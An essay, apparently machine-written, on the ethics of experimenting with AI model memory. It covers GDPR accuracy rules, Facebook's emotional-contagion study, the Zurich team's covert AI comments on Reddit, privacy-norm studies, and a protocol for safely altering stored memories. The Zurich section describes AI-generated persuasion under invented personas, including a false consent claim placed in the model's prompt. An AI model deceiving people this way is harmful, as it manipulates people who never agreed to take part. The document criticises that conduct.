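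The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which complicates experiments that deliberately add a false note about a real person to her assistant's memory. The note is an accurate record of the experiment when it is labeled "experimental condition" in the research files, but the assistant treats it as a fact about her. Her consent doesn't suspend the accuracy requirement, and it is unclear how a regulator would apply that requirement here. Keeping the altered text in a temporary copy, separate from her own account, would reduce the problem.

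### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock tested whether emotions spread between friends online. Facebook's software identified posts that contained positive or negative words and, depending on the user, gave each one a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given view of the feed.

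People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and the reverse happened when they saw fewer negative posts. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. It also noted that software had counted the words, so no researcher read the posts. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later explained that the company wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out. He added that the hidden posts remained available on friends' own pages.

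Critics replied that users couldn't have understood from a general policy that Facebook might try to change their mood, and that they had no chance to opt out. The policy that applied during the experiment didn't mention research. Facebook added the word about four months later. Small average effects also can't rule out harm to a few of the nearly 700,000 people, some of whom may have been depressed.

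Cornell University's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook ran the experiment and the Cornell researcher saw only results. The journal, *PNAS*, never retracted the paper, but it published an expression of concern about consent and opting out. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Kramer apologised for the way the paper described the research and for the anxiety it caused, and Facebook later introduced an internal review process.

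### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They didn't tell the forum's users or moderators. In one condition, a language model read a person's earlier posts and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model used these attributes to write a persuasive reply. The profile served much the same purpose as an assistant's memory, but the people profiled had never used the assistant.

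Some of the comments came from invented characters, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the model that built the profiles also contained a false statement that the users had consented and donated their data.

The researchers argued that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be in real discussions, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. They said a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but believed the question was important enough to justify it.

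The moderators objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, often about painful experiences. They also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the ethics committee. The committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

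After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and announced stricter reviews. It initially defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks small, but the researchers then decided not to publish.

The researchers reported in their draft that personalised replies changed the original poster's mind about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%. Profiling seems to have made the replies only slightly more persuasive, although the researchers couldn't have known this beforehand.

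The posts were public, but that is a limited defence. Under the Common Rule, a US team could probably have used the exemption for public information if it had only analysed the posts, but replying to the posters to change their views would have meant interacting with them. Where the GDPR applied, inferring ethnicity and political orientation would also raise the question of whether the team was processing special categories of personal data.

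### What people consider acceptable

Surveys can show which safeguards people expect, but they can't replace an individual's permission. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States to rate short scenarios about the handling of chatbot data. The scenarios varied in factors such as the content, the purpose and the user's consent. About 82% of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Whether participants found a scenario appropriate depended most on the terms under which the data was shared, which contextual integrity theory calls the transmission principle.

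*PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the study's data, summarises the result differently. It reports that ratings varied sharply with the recipient and purpose, and that consent and anonymisation couldn't fully make up for a sensitive combination of the two. In both accounts, consent makes sharing more acceptable, but they differ on whether it is enough when, for example, an advertiser wants health conversations. The data is public, so other researchers can check both accounts.

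Interviews give a better idea of what people mind about memory itself. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States. Seven welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or bodily needs, because they didn't have to keep explaining them. But assistants also brought up the same information where it didn't belong. After one participant mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning, the assistant ended its answers with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the cap on a water bottle, even when no caregiver was there.

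Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to record the clients' details as the participant's own. It listed organisations where the participant had never worked as their employers.

Five participants found it more acceptable for a company to reuse their information if it wasn't tied to their identity and served a collective purpose. One would limit storage to a year, and another wouldn't want anything medical saved. The sample was small, and the team didn't use it to estimate how common these opinions are.

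Researchers can also withhold a study's focus during recruitment without hiding it from participants, as in the interview study. The advertisements mentioned only everyday use of AI assistants, to avoid influencing people's answers, but the consent form named disclosure of disability as the subject. Carnegie Mellon's ethics board approved the study.

### What a memory preview leaves out

A user can approve a rule about how an assistant uses its memory of her and still misunderstand what the rule allows. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni (2026) studied settings that show one use the rule permits and one it blocks. Suppose a user bought a desk for a temporary workspace. The preview shows that the assistant may suggest a matching shelf but may not conclude that she generally prefers pale wood. She may think she has limited the memory to that workspace, but a rule that lets the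 purchase influence furniture suggestions for her new home would produce the same preview.

For a one-off purchase like this, the editor in the paper has six valid rules. Each rule either allows or forbids the assistant to recall the purchase when asked, and lets it use the purchase in recommendations for no task, only the original task, or any task. The rule that allows recall and recommendations for the original task allows 3 of 16 possible requests and blocks 13, so the editor could show 3 × 13 = 39 different previews of one allowed and one blocked request. In 36 of them, the blocked request is one that every valid rule blocks, so it doesn't help identify the chosen rule. None of the 39 previews is enough to identify the rule.

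Three well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule. They cover whether the assistant may state that she bought the desk, use that fact to recommend something for the same workspace, and use it to recommend something for the new home. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four rules, so no method can always identify the rule from two examples.

In a pilot, 20 people chose a rule, saw an uninformative preview and predicted the outcomes of two uses. Ten of them were wrong or unsure about at least one. After seeing the actual outcomes, none of those ten said the rule matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers and took a median of 41 seconds. No group saw a better preview, so the pilot doesn't show whether one would help.

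Tonni's participants consented and could discard their responses. The pilot collected no identifying or sensitive information, but it had no formal ethics review. Many universities would require review of even a survey this mild, although they might then classify it as exempt.

### Whether terms of service can replace consent

Providers regularly test new versions of their products on users, and the terms of service usually allow the company to improve the service. The case for relying on those terms is strongest when a provider compares two reasonable versions of memory, for example by showing half its users a summary that it rewrites daily and the other half one that it rewrites weekly. If the company asked permission for every such test, people would get so many requests that they would probably click through them. Without a test, it would have to give everyone one version and wouldn't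 know whether that version was worse.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who with several colleagues defended Facebook's experiment in *Nature* in 2014, has made a similar argument about corporate testing in general. People often object to comparing two practices even when they would accept either one untested. If companies face criticism only for publishing their experiments, they may continue them in secret.

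The first objection is that users know little about how their data is used. Christakis found that important details are scattered across policies, help pages and settings. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and a request for it must be separate from other matters, so a general acceptance of terms isn't enough. A provider might rely on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, but it must then weigh those interests against the user's, and the user can object. According to noyb, the Council's amendment would create a general presumption that companies have such an interest when they process data for AI. That would make more tests lawful without requiring users' agreement.

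Agreeing to let an assistant use memory also doesn't settle how it may use each fact. KC and colleagues describe a cancer survivor who has switched on a chatbot's memory and talks to it about fear of the illness returning. National law lets the person withhold the old diagnosis from an insurer. When the chatbot later helps with an insurance form, it doesn't mention cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the person as a higher risk. Each step could be lawful on its own, but the person never agreed to the outcome.

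The argument about comparing two acceptable practices doesn't apply when a provider deliberately inserts an outdated or false memory. No provider would choose that version for its customers, so users in the altered group bear a risk for the sake of research. Terms of service can reasonably cover comparisons between versions the provider would be willing to release, especially with an internal review and an easy way to opt out. A provider that deliberately changes the stored facts about a user should ask for separate consent, even where the law doesn't require it.

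### A protocol for changing real memories

Suppose researchers want to know how often people notice advice based on a stale memory, and plan to recruit 60 adults to use an assistant for five days. The safest approach is to run the assistant in a harness that the researchers control and load it with a copy of each participant's memories. This leaves participants' usual accounts unchanged, which matters because a commercial assistant may keep facts after they are deleted, as Jarin and colleagues found.

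Before the study begins, the ethics board approves which memories the researchers may change and when the study must stop. The consent form should describe the manipulation plainly: "On some days, we will replace up to three correct notes about you with older ones. We won't tell you which until the end." Participants then predict what the assistant may do in a few examples, including at least one action that the rules allow and a similar one that they block. If someone predicts wrongly, the researcher explains the rule again before asking for a signature.

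The researchers should use only facts that the participant confirms were once true, so that they don't invent anything about her. They should exclude health, medicines, money, legal matters, immigration, personal safety, relationships and children. Each participant sees the remaining topics and can remove any without giving a reason. A former favourite café would be suitable, but an old address would not, because her post could end up there. The assistant can draft messages and suggest purchases, but it can't send or buy anything.

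The team encrypts the original copy and records a digital fingerprint of it. The harness marks every altered note in a log that the model can't see, and it tags any new memory the assistant writes while an altered note is in its context. Without these tags, the assistant could copy the old café into a new summary, and the error could remain there after the researchers corrected the altered note.

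A button lets the participant restore her memory and leave at any time without losing payment for the days completed. A researcher checks the logs daily and stops the altered condition if an answer touches an excluded topic or causes more than trivial inconvenience. A small pilot can't establish that the design is safe, because even if none of 60 people suffers harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 5% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

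A consent form that warns participants that some notes may be wrong may make them more careful, so the study would probably underestimate how often people follow stale advice in ordinary use. If the researchers give the same warning to a control group whose notes stay correct, they can still measure the effect of the altered notes among people who have been warned.

On the last day, the team restores the original memories, checks the fingerprint and deletes the tagged notes. It adds back any correct new facts that the participant wants to keep. At the debriefing that same day, she sees each altered note beside the correct one, along with every answer written while an altered note was in use, so she can reconsider anything she did as a result. She can then withdraw her data, knowing what the study involved.

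To protect other people, software on the participant's device removes notes about relatives, clients and friends before the researchers receive the copy. She agrees not to enter other people's private information during the study, and if she does, the team deletes it without analysing it. If she has passed stale advice to someone else, such as the wrong café for a meeting, the team helps her send a correction. After the withdrawal period, the researchers delete the memory copies and keep only coded results. They destroy the list that links the codes to names on a fixed date.
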